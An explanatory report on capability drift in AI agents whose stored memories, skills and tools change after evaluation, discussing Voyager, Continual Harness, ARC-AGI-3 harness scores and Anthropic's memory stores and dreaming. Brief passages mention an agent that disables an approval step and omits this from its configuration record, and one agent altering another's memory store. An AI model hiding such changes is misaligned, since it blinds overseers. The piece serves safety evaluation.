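# Capability drift in AI agent systems that accumulate memories, skills and tools

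## How an agent system changes while its model stays the same

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as reading files, calling other software, checking the result and trying again. Developers normally fix the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, before release, but the rest of the agent can still change a lot. It can keep notes on earlier jobs, save procedures that worked, gain new software to call, and read what other agents have written. Capability drift is an increase or decrease, after an evaluation, in what such a system can do, caused by this stored material rather than by retraining. Developers, customers and safety testers mostly rely on evaluations from before release, so drift affects how long those results stay accurate.

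### The parts of the system

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls outside programs, keeps track of state, and repeats these steps until the task is done.

A model retains nothing by itself and produces each answer from the text that the harness gives it. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as the source of capability, tools as the means of action, skills as the source of procedure and memory as the source of continuity. The harness selects which of these the model sees at each step. A tool here is a program or service that the agent can call, and a skill is a procedure saved as text or code for use on later tasks. If the harness does not load a useful note, the agent cannot use it at that step and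 has to work the matter out again.

Writers classify memories, skills and tools differently. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), for instance, counts external tools as skills and puts system prompts and rule files in a separate category. The larger category, persistent state, is what matters for drift. It covers everything the system keeps from one task to the next: memories, skills, tools and workflows.

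In an invented example, a small wholesaler installs a bookkeeping agent to enter supplier invoices in its ledger. On day 1 the agent has an empty memory store, no saved skills, and two tools, one that reads PDF files and one that writes draft ledger entries. By day 90 the model file is unchanged, but the memory store holds 140 notes about suppliers. The agent also has twelve saved skills, including a currency script it wrote itself, and a third tool that connects to the firm's bank account.

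### One invoice, start to finish

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, write the agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $M_t$ for memory and context, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for the workflow, including any rules that route work between agents. For the bookkeeping agent $\Theta$ never moves. All the change happens in the other three.

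Suppose that on day 12 an invoice arrives from a Danish packaging supplier. The goal $g_t$ is to enter the invoice correctly, and its text is the observation $o_t$. The harness searches the memory store, finds a note that this supplier bills in kroner, and loads it into the prompt. The model converts the amount, calls the ledger tool and drafts an entry that books the whole sum under packaging. Chen and colleagues call this run of steps the execution trace, $\tau_t$. The probability of each possible trace depends on all of $A_t$, so an old note can affect a new entry.

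Then comes feedback, $f_t$. The owner rejects the draft, because part of the total was freight and freight has its own account. From the trace and the feedback, the update mechanism proposes a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$. One candidate is a note: freight from this supplier goes in the freight account. Another is a skill: on every invoice, split out the freight lines before choosing accounts. A selection rule picks one candidate, $\delta_t^{\star}$, or none at all, using an estimate of how useful each would be and a check on whether the system may adopt it. The last step saves the choice:

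$$A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t^{\star})$$

The operator $U$ can also revise, ignore or quarantine the selected change. If it saves the change, a slightly different agent will process the next invoice.

The selection step is the most interesting part. The note can only affect one supplier's invoices, while the skill will affect every supplier's, including those whose prices already include freight and who list it only for information. The only evidence for either is one corrected invoice. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about safety, arguing that success on one task is evidence that an update was useful for that task but doesn't justify using it everywhere.

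An earlier survey, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), uses a coarser notation. The agent system $\Pi$ consists of an architecture, models, context and tools, and a single function turns the old system, its trace and its feedback into a new system, $\Pi' = f(\Pi, \tau, r)$. ($W$ means tools in that survey and workflow in the later one.) This function combines proposing a change, choosing it and saving it, but finding out how a bad procedure got into the library requires separating them.

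### What a test before release covers

Suppose that on day 1 an accountant gives the agent fifty sample invoices and it codes 31 of them correctly. Let $V(A)$ be the expected score of an agent in state $A$ on those invoices, and let $A_0$ be the agent as installed, with an empty memory store and two tools. The accountant's result, 62 per cent, is an estimate of $V(A_0)$. By day 90 the firm is running $A_n$. The model is unchanged ($\Theta_n = \Theta_0$), but $V(A_n)$ may be higher than, lower than or equal to $V(A_0)$.

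Even this assumes that the agent saved nothing during the test. If memory stays on, the agent starts the fiftieth invoice with whatever it saved from the first forty-nine, so the 62 per cent is an average over fifty slightly different systems. Researchers often avoid the problem by isolating each case. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, ran every case in a fresh session, across ten configurations that paired each of five models with two harnesses. This is a sensible way to compare models and harnesses, but the scores only describe agents that have saved nothing from earlier cases.

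*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of what skills contribute to agents, tests them both with memory off and isolated and with memory on. It reports results for each pairing of harness and model, because the harness affects how a model finds its skills through the folders it scans and the number of skill descriptions that fit in the prompt. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify the system tested.

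*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the assumption behind ordinary pre-release testing, which is that a system behaves the same way over time and for every user. Stored experience makes both parts of that assumption false. If two wholesalers install the same bookkeeping agent on the same morning, their agents will differ by day 90, and the accountant's test will no longer apply to either.

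*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, holds that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period in which testers produced it. If that is right, testers have to record a lot for a result to keep a definite meaning. The framework's list includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory and workflow, which is nearly the full tuple. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly calls for a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration at the start of each run. In its worked example, a hypothetical set-up of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the software does not produce that record by itself. Even if a system does generate its own description, an agent with the power to switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of the record.

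### Drift in both directions

In this notation, capability drift on a given test is $V(A_n) - V(A_0)$ with the model's parameters held fixed. It can be positive or negative. Much of the literature uses the word "drift" more narrowly.

Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) defines drift as "progressive degradation" of an agent's behaviour over long use. Its figures come from simulated workflows, so only the definition is usable here. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats drift as decline, calculating it as the rate of degraded tool use with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines procedural drift as the degradation of an agent's skills as it reinforces poor ways of working.

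Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "aging" in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They ran agents with ten different memory systems through 50 to 200 sessions each, tested them at checkpoints on facts from earlier sessions, and found that accuracy fell overall. This is good evidence that memory decays. But the questions were about facts the researchers had planted, so the benchmark can detect lost facts but not new abilities.

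*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the phrase "capability drift" in the upward sense. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns exploitation techniques from conversations with legitimate security researchers, until the original capability test no longer describes it. The essay is about changing weights and sets memory and retrieval aside, on the grounds that a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a fair point about repair, but it has less force for testing, because the bookkeeping agent's score on foreign invoices changes in the same way whether the lesson is stored in the weights or in a text file.

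There is also evidence that the same system can both gain and lose capability as it changes. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) followed successive versions of a self-evolving agent on the board game Gomoku. One evolved version passed 522 game states that the starting version had failed and failed 139 that the starting version had passed, a net gain of 383. Later versions in the same line added no new passes and lost existing ones, and their wins fell to zero. A single test would have shown growth or collapse depending on when it was run.

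Gains can be modest. Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, writes that Microsoft, by its own figures, improved results on two agent benchmarks by about 5 per cent when it switched on procedural memory, which stores successful ways of doing a task. Whether improvement or decline matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A wholesaler loses money if its bookkeeping agent gets worse. But if a test found an agent unable to break into computer networks, improvement matters more, because the result becomes misleading once the agent gets better.

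### Three ways a test goes stale

In the simplest case, the agent has gained state through its own work. On day 90 the accountant runs the same fifty invoices again, and the agent codes 44 correctly. It also gets two wrong that it had right on day 1, because the freight skill now splits lines that it should leave alone. The overall score has risen by 26 percentage points and doesn't show this new fault, which the accountant will find only by comparing the two runs invoice by invoice.

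A test can also become outdated in an afternoon, even if the agent learns nothing. On day 40 the owner connected the bank account, which changed $T$ at once. The agent could now check its ledger against real payments and, if the connection allowed it, make them. The day 1 test contained no payment tasks because the agent had no way to pay. Pacchiardi and colleagues class tools and permissions as affordances, separate from capabilities, because they affect behaviour only in particular situations. This distinction seems right for comparing models, but it makes little difference to somebody who relies on the day 1 result, because the agent can now do something that nobody has tested. New tools can also change what old skills do. A procedure for suspected duplicate invoices that used to end with a question to the owner might now end with the agent checking the bank account itself.

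The hardest change to notice comes from another agent. On day 60, the wholesaler's purchasing agent gained permission to write to the bookkeeping agent's memory store and left a note there that small orders need no purchase order. The bookkeeping agent did not propose, select or save this change to its memory, but the next small invoice went through without being matched to a purchase order. Chen and colleagues include teams of agents that pass plans and findings through shared state among the ordinary settings for self-evolving agents. A log of the bookkeeping agent's own updates would not show the change, so somebody has to monitor the memory store as well as the agent.

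### Changes that are not capability drift

Retraining the model or replacing it with a newer one changes $\Theta$. Developers or customers make these changes deliberately, so they have an obvious time to test the system again. But a model change can also alter the stored state. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the model that maintains a memory could make the system lose facts it had kept until then.

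What an agent learns within a single conversation is lost when the session ends unless the system saves it. If the owner tells the agent to round every amount for the rest of the session, its behaviour changes, but the instruction is gone when the session closes. Pacchiardi and colleagues put this in-context learning on a separate level from storage-based learning, which persists across sessions, and from learning that alters the system's parameters. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish a lasting change of behaviour from temporary obedience to an instruction. If the system saves the rounding instruction in its memory store, the instruction becomes part of $M$.

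An agent system's error rate can also rise because its tasks have changed. If the wholesaler starts importing from Japan in December and the error rate climbs, the agent may be as good as before and the invoices harder. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) treats shifts in users' tasks and preferences separately from changes in memory and skills. Rerunning the original fifty invoices, none of which are from Japan, helps show whether the agent itself has got worse. A stateless baseline, which is the same agent with its persistent state wiped before each task, also helps. If the wiped agent was no worse than the experienced one in November and both do worse by the same amount on the December invoices, the invoices are the likely cause.

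Changes in outside software are harder to classify. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) deals with saved procedures that stop working because a web address, software version or setting has changed. The skill's text is unchanged, so on a strict reading this is a change in the world and not capability drift. Yet stored experience can make the damage worse. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with experience of a tool stopped checking whether the old way of using it still worked. They repeated the outdated usage 69 per cent of the time when the tool's own definition showed the change, and 99 per cent of the time when only the documentation described it. At least some of these experiments kept the experience in the conversation and not in a memory store, so the results may not apply to saved notes. If they do, a bookkeeping agent with ninety days of notes could fail after a ledger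 update that a newly installed copy would handle by reading the manual.

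## Game-playing agents: Voyager and its successors

Games make it easy to study how an agent improves while its model stays fixed, because researchers can set the same task many times and count what the agent achieves. The usual starting point is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore a large world and gather materials to make better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built it around OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could access only through prompts, so everything Voyager learned had to be stored outside the model's weights.

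### How Voyager builds its library

Minecraft sets no goal, so Voyager needs a way to choose its next task. A component called the automatic curriculum prompts GPT-4 to propose one, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has already completed or failed. The prompt specifies that the task should be new but not too hard for the agent at that stage. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with items in random order, the agent found 93 per cent fewer items, because many tasks came up before it had the means to do them.

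GPT-4 then writes a short JavaScript program for the task, and the harness runs it in the game. GPT-4 gets back messages from the game (for example, that the agent needs two more planks) and any error from the code interpreter. A second instance of GPT-4, the verifier, checks the agent's inventory and condition, decides whether the task is done, and suggests a correction if it isn't. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. The verifier's feedback was the most important of the three kinds, since removing the verifier cut the number of items found by 73 per cent.

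A program that passes the check goes into the skill library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of what the program does, and the harness converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, the harness embeds a rough plan for it and loads the five programs whose description embeddings are closest. In a test of 309 cases, those five included the relevant skill 96.5 per cent of the time. In the earlier notation, each success adds one program to $T$.

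### One skill, from first attempt to reuse

The worked examples in Voyager's prompts illustrate this process with a wooden pickaxe. Wang and colleagues wrote them to instruct the models rather than taking them from the log of a single run, but the examples follow the algorithm closely.

The agent's task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and it has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. GPT-4's first program finishes, but there is no pickaxe in the inventory. The verifier marks the task as failed and returns a note that the agent had enough materials, with advice to use three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. The next prompt contains that advice and the failed code. Once a later version of the program produces a pickaxe, the harness saves that version as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

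Later, the task is to mine cobblestone, which requires a pickaxe. The new program, `mineCobblestone`, checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there isn't one. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it reaches stone and mines eight blocks. The agent needs cobblestone to make a furnace, and another program in the library, which smelts iron, calls a furnace-making skill in the same way. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to work out how to make a pickaxe again when a task involves iron.

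In Voyager, saving `mineCobblestone` leaves the text of `craftWoodenPickaxe` unchanged. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites this separation between skills as the reason new tasks don't interfere with old ones. That seems right about storage, but a mistake in `craftWoodenPickaxe` would still affect every program that calls it.

### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agent designs, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. They had to adapt all three because none was made for Minecraft. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the others. It made wooden tools 15.3 times faster, stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. Only Voyager made diamond tools, and it did so in just one of three runs.

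Little of Voyager's early lead over AutoGPT came from its library. Voyager needed 6 rounds on average to make its first wooden tool and 11 to make a stone one. Without the library it needed 7 and 9, while AutoGPT needed 92 and 94. The library started to help at iron tools (21 rounds with it, 29 without), so a test that ended at stone tools would have missed its benefit. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without it, but that difference could easily be chance. Stronger evidence for the library is that the agent without it stopped finding new items later in the run, when tasks increasingly depended on earlier ones.

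A second experiment tested transfer. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it had not done before. It had three attempts at each task, with at most 50 rounds per attempt. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
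| Voyager with its library | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Voyager without a library | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |
| AutoGPT alone | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The second row is close to a stateless baseline. The library raised Voyager's total only from 11 successes to 12, but it cut the rounds needed by 22 to 47 per cent. This shows that the skills transferred, though to a fairly similar world with the same rules and commands as the old one.

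### Copying a capability without copying a model

When Wang and colleagues gave AutoGPT Voyager's library, its successes rose from zero to four out of twelve attempts. AutoGPT already ran on GPT-4, and nobody retrained anything. The library consists of short programs with descriptions, which anyone with access to the files could copy in seconds.

Sharing a skill library can cause capability drift because one agent can gain from another's experience. If someone copied Voyager's library to AutoGPT the day after a test, a count of the tasks AutoGPT had completed would not show the change. Deleting a harmful skill from Voyager would also leave any copies in place.

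AutoGPT's four successes in twelve are still a modest gain. Voyager succeeded in eleven without any library, so the rest of its harness contributed more than the stored skills. One likely reason is that AutoGPT had no verifier and treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error. Both agents also used the same model, and a weaker one might benefit less from the same programs. When GPT-3.5 wrote Voyager's code instead of GPT-4, the agent found far fewer items.

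### Continual Harness

Voyager's designers supplied much by hand, including ready-made commands for mining and crafting and a fixed set of prompts. Karten and colleagues tried to remove most of that in *Continual Harness* (2026). Their agent starts with no memories or hand-made tools and writes its own as it plays. It also creates subagents, which are separate model calls that each handle one part of a task in their own context.

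They describe the stored material at step $t$ as

$$z_t = (p_t, \mathcal{G}_t, \mathcal{K}_t, \mathcal{M}_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the system prompt, $\mathcal{G}_t$ the subagents, $\mathcal{K}_t$ the skills and $\mathcal{M}_t$ the memories. The agent chooses its next action $a_t$ from both the current observation $o_t$ and this material:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t)$$

The model's weights, $\theta$, have no time index because they don't change. The Refiner, another model call, periodically rereads the raw record of play and rewrites all four parts without restarting the game. The agent can therefore revise even its own standing instructions, which Voyager could not do.

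In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, Continual Harness reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a harness that people had built for the purpose. That result doesn't extend to the later parts of either game, but it weakens the natural assumption in testing that a system without specialised tools won't have any until an engineer makes them.

The team then ran Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by acting. The score depends on how few actions the agent uses compared with people. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the model and one run of each of the 25 public games, Continual Harness scored 20.54 per cent and cost $774. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25 per cent with the same model and cost $5,674.

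A list of features would show skills and memory for both Continual Harness and Hermes, but the two systems used them very differently. Karten and colleagues found that 62 per cent of Continual Harness's actions came from saved skills. Hermes made 18,717 tool calls, of which 86 per cent ran code and only 0.07 per cent saved a skill or a memory. It repeatedly wrote useful puzzle solvers as one-off scripts.

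The comparison has some weaknesses. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but it used 15.30 times as many actions as people did on them, while Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many. Part of that gap comes from the stopping rules, because a Continual Harness game ended once a level took more than five times the human number of actions, whereas Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. The 62 per cent figure measures how often the agent used its skills, not how much they helped. Measuring that would require running Continual Harness again with its state wiped between levels.

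Other systems soon reported scores far above 20.54 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three at 99 per cent or more on the same public games within six weeks of the Continual Harness entry. These scores are self-reported, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, doesn't verify them.

More general software has also adopted the design. *Prime Agent* (2026) includes a version of Continual Harness's stored state in which some entries last only for one session and others remain for later ones. Unlike Continual Harness, it keeps the base prompt fixed. Its runtime records the trigger and purpose of each edit and keeps earlier versions, so a user can undo a change. A tester could also use these records to work out which edit preceded a jump in ability.

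### One model with two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, this time on non-public games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises a long conversation when space runs out (compaction).

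Those two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains very little of the gap. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With reasoning effort set to none, they were 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI's earlier analysis, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), suggests why the difference is so large. It looked at an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the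 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was recommending its own software, but the foundation's tests of Astra suggest the same explanation.

The gap in Astra's scores shows how much a system's scores can depend on what it retains between steps. It isn't capability drift, because the testers changed a setting and the agent carried over no lessons from earlier tasks.

Scores from different harnesses are also easy to compare by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far higher than Sol. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

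The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. For harder games it built up small libraries, much as Voyager had done in Minecraft.

### Seven runs of an amusement park

The largest claimed gain is in Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports that a group of agents raised its reward in a business simulation from 12,121 in the first run to 483,019 in the seventh, with no change to any model's weights and no human help between runs. Cognizant built the agents with its own framework, Neuro San, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

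The simulation is Mini Amusement Parks, by Skyfall AI. An agent runs a park for 100 simulated days and makes one decision each day, such as building a ride, hiring a janitor or paying for research. In Cognizant's system, six specialist agents suggest actions for their own areas, and a coordinator picks one. The specialists and the coordinator each read a playbook for their own role. After a run, ordinary code evaluates what happened, keeps the strategies that worked, drops those that failed and rewrites the playbooks for the next run.

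Rewards in this game compound, so a fortyfold rise could reflect a much smaller improvement in skill. Early profit pays for research, which unlocks better rides, which bring in more profit. A few better decisions in the first weeks could therefore multiply the final total. Luck may also contribute. Cognizant notes that results vary between runs of the same agents and that a strong run may be partly due to a fortunate sequence of decisions.

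Repeating one task can show that a system gets better at that task, which is useful to know if the user's work is just as repetitive. The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent, for example, sees the same suppliers every month and would be useful even if it learned only their habits. But repetition can't show whether an agent has learned how to run parks in general or only how to run this one. To find out, a tester could save the playbooks after the seventh run and compare ten runs that start from them with ten that start from the original playbooks, first in the same park and then in one with a different layout and different prices. The second comparison would measure transfer, as Voyager's new-world experiment did on a small scale.

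### Cheap resets and clear feedback

Games arguably make this kind of learning unusually easy. When Voyager's character died, the harness revived it nearby with its inventory intact. The curriculum prompt also barred GPT-4 from proposing tasks that the verifier could not check from the agent's status, which ruled out placing, building, planting and trading. Mini Amusement Parks gives a numerical reward every day. ARC Prize cautions that its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. By contrast, a bookkeeping agent that pays the wrong supplier can't reset and try again, and its owner may not notice the mistake until much later.

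Voyager's own results support part of this objection. Removing the verifier reduced the number of items found by 73 per cent, so with poor feedback growth should be much slower, or the library may fill up with procedures that don't work. In later tests, skills that agents wrote for themselves often added nothing.

Continual Harness partly answers the point about resets, since it learns without restarting. But it still gets unmistakable signals from the game, and on ARC-AGI-3 it ran the Refiner whenever the agent lost or reached a new level. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can corrupt what the agent stores over a long task. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that receive tasks in a single stream, and describes how an overly general lesson can stay in memory and mislead the agent on later tasks. Its remedy is to revise stored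 lessons based on how well they work later, which again requires some way to tell whether a task went well.

Some work outside games also has easy resets and clear feedback. A programmer can run automatic tests on a piece of code and restore the old version if they fail. An attacker can practise breaking into a copy of the target's software and see whether each attempt works. The objection is therefore weakest for hacking, one of the abilities that safety testers most want to rule out. It is strongest for jobs like bookkeeping, where an agent might not discover a mistake until the annual audit.

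## Shared memory in a commercial platform: Anthropic's memory stores and dreaming

Voyager and Continual Harness are research systems, but businesses can now rent an agent that comes with its own persistent state. Claude Managed Agents, a service from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplies a ready-made harness and the computers to run it. Many agents on the service can read and write the same memory, so one agent can use another's experience without anyone copying files.

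### How a memory store works

By default, an agent keeps nothing from a session (one run of the agent) after it ends. Anthropic's *使用代理记忆*, the Chinese edition of its guide to agent memory, explains how developers can change this. The developer creates a memory store, which is a collection of text files with a name and a short description, and attaches it to a session. The store can start empty or with reference material the developer has loaded.

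At the start of the session, the agent receives the store's name and description, plus any developer instructions for using it. Before beginning the task, it checks the store with tools that list, search and read the files. When it finishes, it writes down what it has learned by creating, editing or deleting files. Each file can hold up to 100 KB, and Anthropic recommends many small files over a few large ones.

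Every change to a file also creates a permanent version. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent writes a file on day 12 about how to book freight from the Danish supplier, and the owner adds an exception on day 20. The next session will read the new text, but the platform still has the day 12 text and the owner can go back to it.

A session can have up to eight stores, each with read-only or write access. Write access is the default. A company might give all its agents read-only access to a store of accounting rules and each team a separate store for its own notes. The access setting applies to the session, not the store, so an agent with read-only access can still change if another session with write access, or a person using the web console, edits the files. A tester who sees "read-only" in an agent's settings could easily conclude, wrongly, that its memory cannot change.

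Two writers sharing a file can also overwrite each other's changes, because an ordinary write replaces whatever is already there. To prevent this, the platform lets software make an update conditional on the file's cryptographic fingerprint, so that the update fails if the text has changed since the software read it.

### What happens in a dream

An agent that takes notes during a task has to guess what will be useful later, and it sees only its own work. Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", a background process that reviews past sessions and revises the memory store. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that the process looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have arrived at, and preferences that a team shares. Developers decide how often it runs and whether its changes take effect automatically or wait for human review.

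Dreaming takes a memory store and a batch of session transcripts as input. According to a workshop summary by A2X, a coordinating agent starts one subagent for each session. The subagents check facts and add details such as dates and identifiers, and the system then merges duplicate notes and reorganises the files. The result goes into a new store, so the old one remains available for comparison. Developers choose which model does the dreaming, so the model that rewrites the notes may differ from the one that later reads them. Recording both models in a test is useful because Zhu and colleagues found that changing the model that maintains a memory could lose facts.

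Suppose the purchasing agent finds on Tuesday that a supplier has changed the format of its order numbers. On Wednesday the bookkeeping agent fails to match three of that supplier's invoices, without finding the cause. A dream that covers both sessions could link the failures to the new format and leave a note that lets the bookkeeping agent match the invoices on Thursday.

Anthropic announced dreaming on 6 May 2026 as a research preview that developers had to request. Memory was already in public beta, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*. Access to dreaming may have widened since then.

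Claims about the benefits in commercial use are hard to assess. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*, a summary of a talk by Anthropic's staff, lists better accuracy on repeated tasks, lower cost and shorter delays. To judge these claims, a reader would need to know the tasks, the number of runs, and how the same agents performed without memory.

### Anthropic's tests of memory

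Anthropic published its own experiments in November 2026. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the idea that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will come next. Anthropic sells the product, but these experiments are more detailed than customers' claims, and some include a proper baseline.

One used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each answer, Claude received the correct answer and could write a note for later. Anthropic also ran the models without the folder, which amounts to a stateless baseline. The table gives the average scores from 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean account of the research.

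| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

Opus 5 scored clearly below Opus 5.5 without memory but almost level with it when both had notes. A test without memory would therefore have overstated the gap between them on a long job. The averages also include the early questions, when the folder held little or nothing. If scores rose during the series, the agent was performing above its average by the end.

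Instructions about memory also had a large effect. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 often ignored its notes and did not test its guesses about past mistakes. When Anthropic told it to read the notes first and check those guesses, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives what seem to be the same scores, 0.364 before and 0.641 after, a larger gain than any in the table. By contrast, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures.

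On the commercial platform, developers can write such instructions when they attach a store. Editing one sentence of the instructions could change an agent's results as much as adding the notes did, so a tester should save the instructions along with the files.

(Lorica's article also draws on Continual-ARC, a separate puzzle benchmark. That seems to be the source of two other figures in it: an agent framework that loaded the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions, and a success rate that rose from about 18 to 62 per cent after researchers trained a model's weights.)

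### Ten files and 413 files

Anthropic also had Claude models play Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) compares two of them after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Fable 5, a much newer model, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four.

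Sonnet 3.7 created a file for almost every battle, item and character. Most of these notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time on them. 机器之心 reports that it once created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mainly kept plans and rules it had tested, which the screen would not show again.

Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the comparison covers only one game per model and was described by the company that made both models. Fable 5 might have won more badges even with Sonnet 3.7's notes. But the comparison does show that the size of a memory store is a poor measure of what an agent can do, since the number of files alone would have suggested that Sonnet 3.7 was far ahead.

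A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of memory. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but had written down that it stood east of the mountain when it was on the west side. After leaving the building, Claude therefore acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City.

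Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude compared the notes with the session's transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, the agent went straight back to the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit.

This is a clear example of upward drift, but it comes from a single pair of runs, and the mistake was unusually easy to correct because the transcript contained the building's true location. A transcript of bookkeeping work may contain no such evidence. If the agent books freight to the wrong account and the owner never objects, a dream that reads the session might treat the booking as a success and turn it into a rule.

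### Notes about documents

Dreaming can also create material that no single session produced. Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought, and asked it to build a wiki of linked pages about their contents. Agents running Opus 5 read the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Each session continued from the one before. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and scored the answers against a list of criteria.

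机器之心 reports that with the wiki alone, the share of criteria met rose from 13 per cent after 2 sessions to 48 per cent after 128. An ordinary search tool alone reached 53 per cent. The two together reached 61 per cent and saved about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. An improvement of eight percentage points on 25 questions is modest evidence, and building the wiki took a lot of computing. If the gain is real, though, work done in 128 earlier sessions improved an agent that already had search.

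The wiki's benefit depended on the kind of question. On 24 merger questions, most of which required facts from several documents, an agent with a wiki met 87 per cent of the criteria, while an agent with only search met 73 per cent. On another legal task, where most answers could be found in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case the wiki grew to 203 KB, although its ten source documents totalled only 115 KB.

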